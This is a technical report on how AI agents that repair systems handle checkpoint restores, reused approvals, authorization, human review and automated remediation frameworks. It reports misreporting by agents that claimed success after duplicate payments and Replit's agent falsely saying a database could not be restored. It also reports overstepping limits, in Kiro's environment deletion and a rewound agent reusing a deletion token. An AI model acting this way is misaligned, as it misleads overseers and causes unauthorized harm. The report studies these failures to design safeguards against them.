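In one part of the study, every service accepted idempotency keys and the original request was still in transit when the agent retried. The agents reused the original key in 432 of these retries, and none caused a duplicate. They made up a new key in only two, and both caused duplicates. In another 56, the original request had carried no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. Idempotency keys therefore work well with AI agents as long as the agent still has the original key. Restoring the agent to a point before it chose the key erases it, but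 ordinary software could assign a key to each approved action before the checkpoint and require the agent to use it. Li similarly proposes a single fixed key for each intended action.

The agent could also check the bank's records before it pays. Li found that the strongest models usually did this after a timeout, and so duplicated only 0.5% of the requests that had gone through without a confirmation. But the timeout alerted those models to a possible problem, while a restored agent may have no sign that anything happened. Checking also fails if the original request is still on its way, because the records don't show it yet. The same models caused duplicates in 56% of those cases. In 90% of all trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the retailer couldn't rely on the agent's report to discover a double payment.

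Changing when the agent saves its progress doesn't solve the problem either. If it acts before saving, a crash between the two steps leaves no record of the action, and the agent repeats it. If it saves first, a crash leaves a record of an action that never happened, and the agent skips it. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 workflows that sent payments or messages or changed resources, and made each one fail between the two steps. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it saved first. Because they placed every failure between the steps, the results don't measure how often crashes happen there, but they do show that the agent can't solve the problem without help from the service that carries out the action.

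Duplicates also happen outside the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues collected complaints about 12 agent frameworks, including complaints that CrewAI agents sent the same emails again and that the automation tool n8n repeated charges. Not all of the complaints involve a restore, and they can't show how common the problem is.

### A single-use approval before and after a restore

Zheng and colleagues call it authority resurrection when a restore makes a single-use approval usable again. The term applies equally well to a revoked permission that a restore brings back, such as the gateway's leaked key.

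Suppose that, some days after the incident, the retailer lets its security agent refund customers who were charged twice because of a fault. The engineer on duty must approve each refund by issuing a digitally signed token with a unique number. At 16:00 she approves an $80 refund. The agent receives the token, and its framework saves a checkpoint. At 16:01 the agent sends the token to the refund service, which pays the customer. At 16:02 the agent crashes, and the framework restores the 16:00 checkpoint. The agent now has the token but no record of using it, so it asks for the refund again.

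What happens next depends on how the refund service checks tokens. The table also covers a worse incident, in which the retailer has to restore the refund service to its 16:00 state as well.

| What the refund service checks | Use at 16:01 | Use after a restore of the agent | Use after a restore of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signature only | Pays | Pays again | Pays again |
| The signature and a list of used tokens on its own disk | Pays and lists the token | Refuses | Pays again |
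| The signature and a list of used tokens on a separate system | Pays and lists the token | Refuses | Refuses |

A token's signature stays valid after the token is used, like the signature on old firmware, so a service that checks only the signature can't tell a used token from a new one. A list of used tokens solves this until a restore removes the latest entries.

Zheng and colleagues tested the first two kinds of check with a more malicious example. A manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent carries it out. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and has it reuse the token to delete another customer's data. When the server checked only the signature, the second deletion succeeded in both trials. When the server kept a record of used tokens, it refused every attempt. The server's check involves no chance, so more trials would give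 the same result, though two would be very few for measuring how a language model behaves. The experiment doesn't show how many real approval services keep no record of used tokens.

The retailer can also limit the damage by naming the customer and the amount in the signed token. Nobody can then use it for a different refund, although the agent can still repeat the same one. An expiry time of ten minutes would make most old tokens useless after a restore, but not a token that the agent used a minute before it crashed. Both measures work best alongside a list of used tokens.

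### Replaying the old result or starting a new branch

To remedy this, Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a component between the agent and its tools. It logs every action the agent can't reverse, including the tool, the details of the request and the response. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with this log and sorts it into one of three groups.

If a request has the same meaning as an earlier one and differs only in details such as the time or reference number, ACRFence returns the recorded response instead of repeating the action, which Zheng and colleagues call a replay. If the request differs in substance, such as by naming another recipient, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier entry. The agent can then continue only by an explicit fork, which starts a new branch of the work with its own identifier. If the request would reuse a spent credential,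 ACRFence warns the agent before the call.

In the refund example, ACRFence would recognize the repeated request despite its new reference number and return the confirmation from 16:01. The customer would receive only one refund, and the agent could continue working. The option to fork matters because people often rewind an agent so that it can try something else, which it couldn't do if the system forced it to repeat its old actions.

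Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but did not implement ACRFence, so nobody knows yet how well it would work. They acknowledge that the model that compares requests may misjudge one and that an attacker may try to mislead it. Some requests are hard to classify even without an attacker. If the shop owed the same customer two $80 refunds, the second would look much like a repeat of the first.

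A recorded response may also be out of date. Suppose the agent blocked a network address, an engineer removed the block, and the agent then went back to a checkpoint from before the block. Replaying the recorded response would indicate that the address is blocked when it isn't.

For approvals, a plain list of used tokens is the better choice because it needs no judgement about meaning. ACRFence would be more useful for actions such as sending an email, where the receiving service often accepts neither tokens nor idempotency keys.

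### Keeping the record outside the restore

The last row of the refund table shows why the record of used approvals, like the list of revoked keys, must be kept where the restore cannot overwrite it.

Even security software can have this problem. Many companies use HashiCorp's Vault to store passwords, encryption keys and access tokens for their other systems. In a 2024 case, according to a user's bug report that Zheng and colleagues cite, someone used a single-use token to create a Vault snapshot, and when they restored the snapshot, the token reappeared and nobody could revoke it. Vault probably copied its database while the token was still valid, so the copy still contained the token after it expired in the running system.

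HashiCorp's *Restore a Vault snapshot* confirms that a restore replaces Vault's token records. An operator who rebuilds a Vault cluster receives a new root token, which grants full control. The instructions describe this token as temporary because the snapshot will overwrite the cluster's state. Zheng and colleagues take the bug report as proof that authority resurrection happens in production software, but it is only one report and involves no AI agent or attack.

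Restoring only what was lost reduces the risk. HashiCorp explains that customers who lost a single secret used to have to restore the whole cluster, and with a ten-minute-old snapshot they could lose every legitimate change made since. Vault Enterprise 1.20 let customers load a snapshot alongside the running system and recover only the missing secret, at first for just one of Vault's storage types. This leaves the running system's token records unchanged. The person recovering the secret still has to check that nobody changed or deleted it on purpose, because an attacker may have the old password.

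Restoring outdated records can also take away access that people should still have. In *How to properly restore a PITR DynamoDB backend*, a question on HashiCorp's user forum, Ben described starting a second Vault server from an old copy of the database to recover deleted data. The second server revoked database credentials that the main server had extended after the copy was made. The only remedy another user could suggest was a firewall to stop the restored server from contacting other systems. This is another reason for the retailer to restore the gateway on an isolated network first.

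To follow the rule, the retailer could keep its lists of revoked keys and used approvals on a separate server that the security agent can't restore or edit. The gateway would check that server every time someone presents a key or a token, because an earlier answer may no longer hold. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Detour Is the Danger* with 112 scripted operations that relied on outdated authority. A static check rejected none of them, while a check of the current authorization at the moment of execution rejected all 112 and still allowed legitimate recoveries. The tests ran prepared scripts on a local machine, so they show that the logic is sound but not how it would perform in a large company.

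Ma and colleagues also give each recovery plan a single-use identifier, which their system uses up even if the plan then fails its checks. Otherwise, an agent could keep resubmitting an old plan until it happened to pass. The drawback is that an agent has to submit a new plan even if the error in the old one was harmless.

If the gateway can't reach the separate record, the retailer must either refuse every key, which stops payments, or trust a recent copy, which may lack the latest revocations. The record also needs backups, and restoring it from one would cause the original problem again. The retailer should then treat every approval from before the restore as spent, replace any key it may have revoked since the backup, and give the agent new authority for the remaining work. The engineer would have to approve some refunds again, after checking with the banks which ones had already gone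 through.

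## Who may authorize a recovery action

When the security agent proposes to restore the 02:00 snapshot, neither the agent nor any one person at the retailer has all the information relevant to the decision. The payments manager, who is responsible for the gateway, knows the consequences of losing twelve hours of payment records. The incident lead, who directs the response to the attack, knows which other machines the attacker may have reached. The administrator knows about the leaked key.

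### Five possible sources of authority

Authority for the restore could come from the system's owner, the incident lead, a second person who checks somebody else's decision, a standing authorization, or a policy engine, which is a program that checks each request against written rules and allows or refuses it. The times in the table are rough estimates because they depend on who is on duty.

| Source | What it adds | Speed | How it can fail | Who answers for the result |
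|---|---|---|---|---|
| System owner | The value of the data and the cost of downtime | Minutes to hours | Underestimates the attack in order to reopen sooner | The owner |
| Incident lead | The extent of the attack and the best order of repairs | Minutes | Overlooks what the business would lose | The incident lead |
| Second person | A fresh look at the proposal | Adds minutes or more | Agrees without checking | Both people |
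| Standing authorization | A judgment made in advance, without time pressure | No wait | Doesn't fit the incident, or is out of date | Whoever approved the rule |
| Policy engine | Facts it can look up, such as revoked keys | Seconds or less | Applies a bad rule or relies on wrong data | The owners of the rule and the data |

A policy engine has no authority of its own, because it only applies rules that people have approved. If it lets the agent restore the gateway under a rule that the payments manager approved in March, she is still responsible for the outcome.

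The owner and the incident lead can reasonably disagree about timing. The payments manager may want the gateway back at once, while the incident lead wants to wait. Bartock and colleagues warn that an early recovery can show an attacker that the victim has noticed the intrusion. The attacker may then change tactics, and responders may lose track of which machines are affected. Before recovery begins in earnest, they want responders to know the attacker's basic aim, or to have an expert confirm that it isn't apparent. They also want responders to be highly confident that they know how the attacker is keeping access, or that the attacker doesn't intend to stay. They accept that a ransomware deadline may force an organization to act with less information.

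For a full restore of the gateway, the retailer therefore needs the judgment of both the payments manager, who can accept the loss of data, and the incident lead, who can decide whether the time is right. A standing authorization would be enough for replacing one file on a test server.

### Naming people before the incident

Bartock and colleagues advise organizations to document the conditions for starting the recovery plan, who has the authority to start it, and how to notify the recovery staff. The decision may fall to the incident response team, the head of information security or the business owners rather than the staff who carry out the recovery. Naming at least two managers means the plan doesn't depend on one person being available.

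Those managers also need a safe way to answer. Advanced attackers often monitor a victim's production systems, so Bartock and colleagues want recovery plans to include a way to communicate outside those systems. If the retailer collected approvals by company email, an attacker in the mail system could read the recovery plan or perhaps forge an approval. The retailer could use a separate approval service and keep the managers' phone numbers somewhere that doesn't depend on the company network.

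Bartock and colleagues wrote in 2016 for recovery plans whose steps people had chosen beforehand, so a manager who activated one could find out what would happen next. When an agent carries out the recovery, activating the plan doesn't settle which snapshot the agent will choose or how much of the disk it will overwrite. The named managers must either approve those choices or have set limits on them in advance.

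### Why the agent that diagnoses should not authorize

A repair proposal contains a diagnosis and a suggested fix. If the diagnosis is mistaken, an agent that reviews its own proposal will probably judge the fix by the same mistaken diagnosis. An attacker could exploit this. For example, an attacker with a leaked key that no longer works might tamper with a file to get the agent to restore a snapshot in which the key still worked. If the agent could approve its own restore, the attacker would have to deceive only the agent.

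An agent can also be wrong about which repairs are possible. In July 2025, Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that he could not restore his deleted database. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson said the agent had "hallucinated" this claim. Replit responded by making the agent search the company's documentation for more accurate answers.

Better answers from the agent would help, but a person deciding on a recovery shouldn't have to rely on them. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up data he could still recover. The person deciding needs a list of available checkpoints directly from the backup system. Separating diagnosis from authorization therefore matters for decisions not to restore as well as decisions to restore.

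### When both roles go to AI

An organization that doesn't want to wait for a person may use a second AI system to review the agent's proposals. This keeps some separation between proposing and approving actions if the reviewer has its own account, has instructions that the agent can't edit, and can refuse proposals but not make them. An attacker who takes over the agent's account then can't issue approvals. These protections work even if both systems run on the same model.

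They do less against honest mistakes, because the reviewer may make the same ones. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon blamed an incident in its retail business on an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A reviewing model from any company might well have agreed with the advice if it had consulted the same wiki. The engineer, a human in the approval chain, didn't catch the error.

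A reviewer may catch far fewer of an agent's errors if both models trust the same sources. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer that catches 80% of the errors would let 10 through. Now suppose that 30 of the 50 errors come from a wiki that both models trust. If the reviewer misses all 30 and catches 80% of the other 20, it catches only 16 errors and lets 34 through.

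The reviewer should therefore work from different evidence. For the gateway, it could read the backup catalogue, the list of revoked keys and the record of recent changes before it sees the agent's explanation. Ordinary software can run many of these checks without a model, and an attacker can't change its results through persuasion.

Delay is a weaker objection to an AI reviewer than to a human one, because a model can usually answer in seconds or minutes, while restoring a large disk may take much longer. But the reviewer can refuse a good repair, which leaves the gateway offline until a person steps in. An organization that counts only the bad repairs its reviewer stopped will therefore overestimate the benefit of having one.

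A reviewing model can decide for the payments manager that losing twelve hours of records is acceptable only if she has already set out when it would be. The model is useful for stopping bad proposals, but its agreement should not replace her approval.

### Requiring two people

Under dual authorization, an action runs only after two authorized people approve it. NIST SP 800-53 includes several optional controls for dual authorization, and three are relevant to recovery actions. AC-3(2), the most general, applies to any privileged commands or other actions the organization chooses. CM-5(4) applies to changes to system components and information the organization selects, and CP-9(7) applies to the deletion or destruction of backups it selects.

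The retailer could use AC-3(2) by adding full restores of production servers to its list of actions that require dual authorization. It could also use CM-5(4), since a rollback is a change. CP-9(7) would apply if the agent proposed deleting old snapshots to make room for new ones, because that can remove the only way to recover from a later mistake.

An agent's proposal plus one engineer's approval doesn't meet these controls, because NIST requires two people. NIST suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder. It also tells organizations to consider the risks of dual authorization when public safety or the environment depends on an immediate response.

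Two people can make the same mistake, just as two models can, particularly if both read only the agent's summary. The retailer would gain more by giving them different questions. The payments manager could review what the restore would destroy, and the incident lead whether it would remove the attacker.

A disputed incident at AWS shows the risk of letting one person's permissions authorize a recovery action. According to a Financial Times report that The Standard summarized, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system that AWS customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed in December 2025. Clubic's *Problème IA ou humain ?* adds that Kiro was trying to solve a problem, which makes the rebuild a recovery action. Kiro had an engineer's permissions, and that engineer didn't need a colleague's approval, which AWS usually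 requires.

Amazon disputes much of this. It attributes the disruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It describes the event as brief and limited to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization before any action by default, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon calls the Financial Times's report of a second outage involving an AI tool entirely false.

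The accounts disagree about whether to blame the AI, but they agree that the engineer's access was too broad, and that matters more for authorization. Even if Kiro had asked for permission, it would have asked the engineer whose excessive access it was already using. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for production access, which adds another person to the decision.

### How two products ask for approval

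Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has two main modes. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for someone to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test systems and routine checks. Only users with the product's administrator role can approve an action.

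The default settings don't always match that advice. An agent starts in Review mode, but a new incident response plan starts in Autonomous mode, and the plan's setting takes priority over the agent's. A customer who creates a plan for production incidents must change the setting to get the recommended protection. Microsoft had promised in an earlier announcement, *What's New in Azure SRE Agent*, that by default the agent would never change Azure resources without explicit human approval.

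In Review mode, the approval buttons appear only for changes to Azure infrastructure. The agent can send an email or post to a chat channel without approval, unless the customer has added separate controls. At the retailer, an agent in this mode might have to wait for permission to restart a server but could email customers about the breach immediately.

If the agent lacks permission for an action, it asks for temporary access to act on the user's behalf, even in Autonomous mode. A user who agrees approves the repair and also lets the agent use their access temporarily. If the user has broad access, such a request deserves more care than an ordinary one.

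Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects computers from malicious software, has taken a different approach. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* lists five levels:

| Level | What needs a person's approval |
|---|---|
| Full automation | Nothing that Defender has judged malicious |
| Approval for all folders | Repairs to any file |
| Approval for core folders | Repairs in operating system folders, such as the Windows folder |
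| Approval for non-temporary folders | Repairs outside temporary folders |
| No automation | Not applicable, because no automated investigation runs |

The three middle levels use a file's location as a rough guide to how much harm a mistaken repair could do. Under a separate rule described by Microsoft, an investigation that found the same threat on ten or more further devices needed approval before it could expand to them.

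Microsoft has since moved further towards automatic action. Its *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026) announced that from early September these investigations would no longer run separately and Defender's antivirus would detect and respond to threats automatically. The notice doesn't mention the five levels, which were still in the documentation on 31 August, according to Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026). Customers who rely on an approval step should therefore test whether it still works.

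Defender also has an undo function for nine kinds of action, including isolating a device, quarantining a file and stopping a service. Microsoft lets only Security Administrators and Global Administrators undo a file quarantine. According to a reply in *Defender XDR*, a thread on Microsoft's community forum, a custom role can let somebody quarantine files but not release them. It is sensible to restrict releasing files more tightly than quarantining them, because a mistaken release can put a malicious program back on a working computer, while a mistaken quarantine usually makes one file unavailable.

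### What the approver needs to see

In Microsoft's example of an approval request, the Azure agent finds that high memory use is slowing an application, proposes a restart, and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. That is probably enough information for restarting a simple web application, but an equally short request to restore the gateway could leave out everything that makes the restore dangerous.

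The approver of a rollback needs to know what would be rolled back, which earlier state it would return to, and everything that would be lost or brought back. The retailer's request might contain the following.

| Item | Content for the gateway | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The production payment gateway, whole disk | The retailer's list of systems |
| State to restore | The 02:00 snapshot, with its identifier | The backup catalogue |
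| What would be lost | Twelve hours of payment records and logs, and the morning's patch | A comparison of the snapshot with the current disk |
| Access that would return | The key revoked at 09:00 | The separate list of revoked keys |
| Reason | A tampered file, with the evidence for it | The agent |
| Alternatives | Replace the file, or fail over to the spare | The agent and the recovery plan |

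The agent supplies the reason for the action and some of the alternatives, but other systems supply the facts most likely to change the approver's decision. This protects the approver if the agent has misunderstood the gateway or left out facts that weigh against the action.

The repair itself can be divided in a similar way. Avinash Rajeev of the consulting firm PwC told IT Brew that agents can help coordinate work, but that a conventional script should carry out critical tasks such as updating a database. The script can record who ran it, what it changed and when, and save an "undo file" that describes the original state. An approver who has read the script knows which steps will follow, whereas an agent may still change its plan after approval.

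### Approval fatigue

A full request helps only if somebody reads it. Approval fatigue is the tendency to check requests less carefully as their number grows, especially when nearly all of them have been fine. An engineer who has approved 60 harmless restarts in a week may approve the 61st request without noticing that it is for a restore.

Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and switch the kinds they consistently approve to Autonomous mode. But consistent approval may mean either that the agent was right every time or that the engineer stopped reading, and a log that contains only approvals and denials doesn't show which.

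Short trials are also weak evidence, even when people review carefully. If an agent makes 20 correct proposals in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. That error rate may be acceptable for restarting a test server, but not for overwriting a payment database.

Microsoft reports in its documentation on Defender's automation levels that Defender removed 40% more high-confidence malware for customers who chose full automation than for those who chose a lower level. The result is plausible, since repairs that need approval don't happen if nobody approves them. But customers chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how often they were attacked. The figure also excludes mistaken removals of legitimate files and doesn't measure how well people reviewed the requests they answered.

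The retailer could measure that in exercises by mixing deliberately wrong proposals in with the real ones, on a test system where approving them does no harm, and counting how many the engineers reject. If they approved 5 out of 20 wrong restores, the retailer could estimate that its human check misses roughly a quarter of such errors, although a sample that small makes the estimate imprecise. It could then test whether a clearer request or a lighter workload improved the result.

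Asking for approval less often should also help. If standing authorizations cover routine repairs, each request that reaches a person is more likely to deserve attention. A full restore should look different on the screen from a restart, for instance by requiring the approver to select the snapshot instead of pressing the button used for a restart.

### Writing the decision down

Unless the retailer writes these decisions down, its staff will have to work out what the agent may do from product settings, old tickets and memory. The retailer can record the decisions in one table, with a row for each kind of recovery action that states who authorizes it, who is accountable for it, what could still go wrong, and when the retailer will reconsider the decision.

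| Recovery action | Authorization | Who answers for it | Remaining risk | Reconsider after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail over to the spare | Standing authorization | Payments manager | The spare may have the same weakness | A failed switch, or six months |
| Replace one tampered file | Standing authorization, if the agent first saves a copy | Incident lead | The agent may have missed other damage | A wrong replacement, a new AI model, or six months |
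| Restore the whole gateway | Standing authorization if the snapshot passes the key and patch checks and no payment records would be lost; otherwise the payments manager and the incident lead | Payments manager | Recent legitimate changes may disappear | Any full restore, or six months |
| Delete a snapshot | Two administrators | Head of infrastructure | A mistaken deletion may be permanent | Any disputed deletion, or a year |

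The same agent has different amounts of freedom in different rows because it can be reliable at replacing files and still choose bad snapshots. Some organizations also use scoring rules to decide which actions go to a person, and the table can record the results.

Expiry dates matter because a trigger such as "a wrong replacement" works only if somebody notices the mistake. When a rule expires, the agent can keep proposing the action, but a person should approve each one until the responsible manager renews the rule. The retailer should reopen the decision before the expiry date if it adopts a new AI model, since it based its trust on how the previous model behaved.

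The table doesn't restrict the agent by itself. Somebody has to set the agent's permissions to match it and check from time to time that they still do. In the AWS case, Amazon's explanation was that a role had broader permissions than expected, a mismatch that such a check should find.

### When nobody answers

The retailer may be unable to reach either manager at 03:00 on a Sunday, so it needs to decide in advance what happens then. Under Defender's approval levels, for example, a request expires after seven days, and Microsoft then treats it as rejected.

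If nobody answers a request to approve a restore that would destroy data, refusal is the right default, because silence doesn't show that anyone has weighed the loss. But refusal alone may leave an attacker active. Everywan points out that the default setting for some older Defender customers required approval for every file repair. If nobody watched the queue, Defender could have detected threats for years while its proposed repairs expired unanswered. Everywan sells round-the-clock monitoring and doesn't say how many such customers there were, but the risk follows from the settings.

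The retailer could avoid both problems by escalating the request in steps. It would go to the payments manager and the incident lead, and after five minutes to their named deputies. If nobody had answered after fifteen minutes, the agent would isolate the gateway and fail over to the spare under its standing authorization. The restore would still wait for a person to approve it. Bartock and colleagues similarly include approved workarounds in a recovery plan for systems that staff can't restore in time.

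A seven-day limit might be reasonable for a suspicious file on an idle laptop, but it would be far too long for a payment gateway. The timer should run outside the agent so that the agent can't extend it or treat a lack of response as approval.

### Break-glass access

Sometimes the normal approval process is broken. An attack may have disabled the system that staff use to sign in, which organizations often have to restore before they can recover much else. The people entitled to approve its recovery may then be unable to log in to do so.

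Break-glass access lets a trusted person bypass the normal controls in such an emergency. The name comes from alarms that people reach by breaking a pane of glass, which is quick but leaves obvious evidence. The retailer could keep two emergency accounts that don't depend on its usual sign-in system and store their credentials in a safe. Using either account would alert several people at once, and the retailer would replace the credentials afterwards.

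SP 800-53 includes an optional control, AC-3(10), for audited overrides of automated access controls. The organization decides in advance which roles may use the override and under what conditions. The security agent should not have any of these roles. If it could declare an emergency and use the override, it could free itself from every other limit, and an attacker could mislead it into doing so.

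An emergency may justify skipping a step that takes too long, such as waiting for a second manager, but it rarely justifies skipping a check that takes seconds. Someone who uses break-glass access to restore the gateway can still compare the snapshot with the list of revoked keys, and copy the current disk if there is time. If they have to restore a snapshot that contains the leaked key, they should keep the gateway isolated until someone has revoked the key again.

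Someone other than the person who used emergency access should review its use, preferably the next working day. The reviewer should establish what that person changed, whether the emergency was real, and whether any temporary access is still open. A bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, because the person had to act on what was known at the time. If staff use emergency access every month, the normal approval process is probably too slow or the standing authorizations too narrow, and the managers who approved those rules should change them.

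## Deciding which recovery actions may run without human approval

A manager has to decide which recovery actions the retailer's agent may take under a standing authorization, which lets it act without asking anyone first. The usual rule is that an action may run automatically if somebody can reverse it and its blast radius (the number of systems, users or records it could affect if it is wrong) is small. A person has to approve any other action.

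The rule makes sense because a narrow mistake hurts few people, and the harm from a reversible one mostly stops once someone reverses it. It also suits organizations that don't yet trust their agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on a survey and interviews with people who build agents for real use, found that reliability was their main difficulty and that many teams dealt with it by restricting what their agents could do alone.

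However, the cost of a reversible mistake depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the security agent wrongly blocks a group of customers, which costs the retailer $200 a minute in lost sales. The mistake costs $2,000 if an engineer notices after ten minutes, but $96,000 if nobody notices for eight hours overnight, even though the block is equally easy to remove in both cases. An action is therefore safe to automate only if somebody or something will notice soon after it goes wrong.

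### GuardedAct: a score for each action

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the usual rule as a formula. The paper's system, GuardedAct, repairs applications made up of many small services. A language model receives a diagnosis, a map of which services depend on which, and recent measurements. It proposes actions from a fixed list of five types and cannot write its own commands.

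GuardedAct tries out each proposal in a digital twin, a simplified copy of the application that replays the last five minutes of measurements. It simulates the 60 seconds after the action and counts a service as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. The blast radius is then

B = sum of w × p

for all services within three steps of the target. Here w is how busy a service is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the fraction of the simulated minute for which it is degraded. If an action degrades a busy service (w = 0.8) for half the minute and a quiet one (w = 0.2) for all of it, B is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

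GuardedAct combines this with reversibility in a score called rollback confidence:

RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for the same incident, and r is the reversibility of the action's type, from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues set the r values using 30 hand-labelled past recoveries. By default, an action runs automatically if RC is at least 0.6 and otherwise goes to a person.

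When an action has the largest blast radius in its incident, B / Bmax is 1 and RC equals r. A configuration rollback (r = 0.90) then runs without approval, while a restart (r = 0.10) needs a person's approval. The table shows how large the blast radius of each type of action can be before a person has to approve the action.

| Action | r, which is also the lowest possible RC | Runs automatically if B is at most |
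|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | Any size |
| Limiting the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% of Bmax |
| Shifting traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 57% of Bmax |
| Draining a service of its work | 0.20 | 50% of Bmax |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of Bmax |

The first row follows from the formula because B can never exceed Bmax. The formula therefore subtracts at most 1 − r, and RC is never below r. Under this rule, a configuration rollback never needs human approval, however much damage the simulation predicts. Raising the threshold to 0.9, the highest value Cai and colleagues tried, would not change that.

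No other part of GuardedAct closes this gap. It labels each action as low, medium or high risk, and Cai and colleagues write that only low-risk actions run automatically, but their decision rule doesn't include the label. The fixed list excludes unfamiliar actions but not large rollbacks. A health check can trigger a reversal, but only after the action has run.

Dividing by Bmax causes another problem, because it makes the score depend on what else the model proposes. Suppose a restart has a blast radius of 0.8. If it is the only proposal, it scores 0.10 and goes to a person for approval. If the model also proposes an action with a blast radius of 2.0, the same restart scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 and runs. A fixed upper limit on B, above which every action needs approval, would solve both problems.

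### How GuardedAct performed

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a demonstration social network running as 30 small units on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. They injected five faults, including a memory leak and a wrong setting, 100 times each. They compared GuardedAct with a model that ran its own repairs directly, a fixed set of rules, and a model limited to the five action types but with no simulation or score.

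| Result | Model alone | Fixed rules | Model with fixed list | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services degraded by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Successful reversals after a failed health check | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

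The fixed list alone accounted for more than half of the reduction in damage, and it is also the simplest measure to copy. Simulation and scoring reduced the damage further but added about eight seconds per action. Even with them, one in ten attempted reversals failed, so a high reversibility score does not guarantee that an undo will work.

Cai and colleagues don't describe who reviewed the 35% of actions that GuardedAct sent to a person, or how. The full system's recovery time of 61.4 seconds leaves almost no time for review, because the version without simulation took 52.6 seconds and simulation adds eight. An organization whose engineers take five minutes to respond should expect much slower recovery.

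Removing only the score reduced recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points, more than removing both the score and the simulation did, which is hard to explain. The overall comparison is therefore better evidence than the estimates for individual parts.

When Cai and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the rate of harm fell from 12% to below 2%, but recovery fell from 94% to 65% and the share of actions sent to a person rose from 5% to 80%. They recommend a value between 0.55 and 0.70, but that range suits their test application, and an organization would have to find its own.

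The GuardedAct paper acknowledges that the system may automatically run an action that looks safe in simulation but targets the wrong service. The simulation also measures only speed and errors. Restoring a leaked key slows nothing down and causes no errors, so it would add nothing to the simulated blast radius.

### SENTINEL-RL: classes instead of scores

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) applies the usual rule to security teams tracking an attacker from one machine to another. Its design sorts actions into three tiers instead of calculating a score. Gathering information, such as reading logs, runs automatically. Reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, runs automatically once a second AI agent, the critic, has checked the reasoning behind it. Irreversible or high-stakes actions need a person's approval.

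Fixed classes are easier to review than a formula because a manager can read the whole list in a few minutes. But somebody has to assign each action to a class, and the right class isn't always obvious. Vallabhaneni and colleagues require approval for disconnecting a machine from the network, even though an administrator can usually reconnect it. That is a sensible choice for a payment gateway, but it is based on how much harm the interruption would do rather than on whether anyone can reverse it.

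The paper is also inconsistent about the middle tier. One part requires a person to click an approval button before any change to the infrastructure, but another allows reversible containment to run without approval. A company that adopted the design would have to resolve this before it could specify what the agent may do.

SENTINEL-RL is meant to simulate each containment action on a digital twin of the network before the action runs. The simulation should reveal mistakes such as quarantining the only server that translates web addresses, which would cut off every other machine. The agent must also write a reversal script for each action it proposes. The script is attached to the incident ticket, and an analyst can run it with one click.

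A ready-made script saves time when a containment action turns out to be a mistake, but Vallabhaneni and colleagues do not specify who may run it or whether anything rechecks it first. Suppose the agent disables an employee's account at 10:00 because of strange logins and attaches a script to re-enable it. At 11:00, investigators confirm that an attacker has the password. At noon, an analyst who hasn't heard this runs the script after the employee complains, and the attacker can log in again.

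The script was correct at 10:00, but by noon it was out of date, like the gateway's 02:00 snapshot on a smaller scale. Running it should count as a new recovery action, so the system should first check that the analyst may restore this account and that nobody has since added a reason to keep it disabled. Microsoft similarly restricts who may release quarantined files. Scripts also cannot undo every action, because they cannot restore data that the agent wiped without keeping a copy.

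The evaluation covers none of these safeguards. Vallabhaneni and colleagues measured how fast the system loaded login records, how fast it raised alerts, and how well it identified attacks in recorded data from Los Alamos National Laboratory. About 91% of the events it flagged were part of an attack, and it found 87% of the attack events. A written recommendation reached the analyst's screen after a median of 6.3 seconds.

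The trained part of the system chooses among five actions, four that gather evidence and one that ends the investigation with a verdict. It never selects a containment action. The tiers, the simulation and the reversal scripts are therefore proposals, and the good detection results don't show that they work.

### STRATUS: act, measure and undo

GuardedAct and SENTINEL-RL try to predict whether an action will do harm. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the agent act, measures the result, and undoes the action if it made things worse. It repairs cloud applications with four agents, one each to detect faults, diagnose them, repair them and undo failed repairs. Only the repair and undo agents can change anything.

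Its central rule, transactional no-regression, requires that a repair never leave the system in a worse state than it was in before. Chen and colleagues measure the state with a severity score:

severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service promises + w3 × unhealthy machines

The weights w1, w2 and w3 reflect how much each problem matters, and a total outage has infinite severity. The repair agent groups up to 20 commands into a transaction, records the state, and then runs the commands. If the severity is higher afterwards, the undo agent restores the recorded state; otherwise, the change stays.

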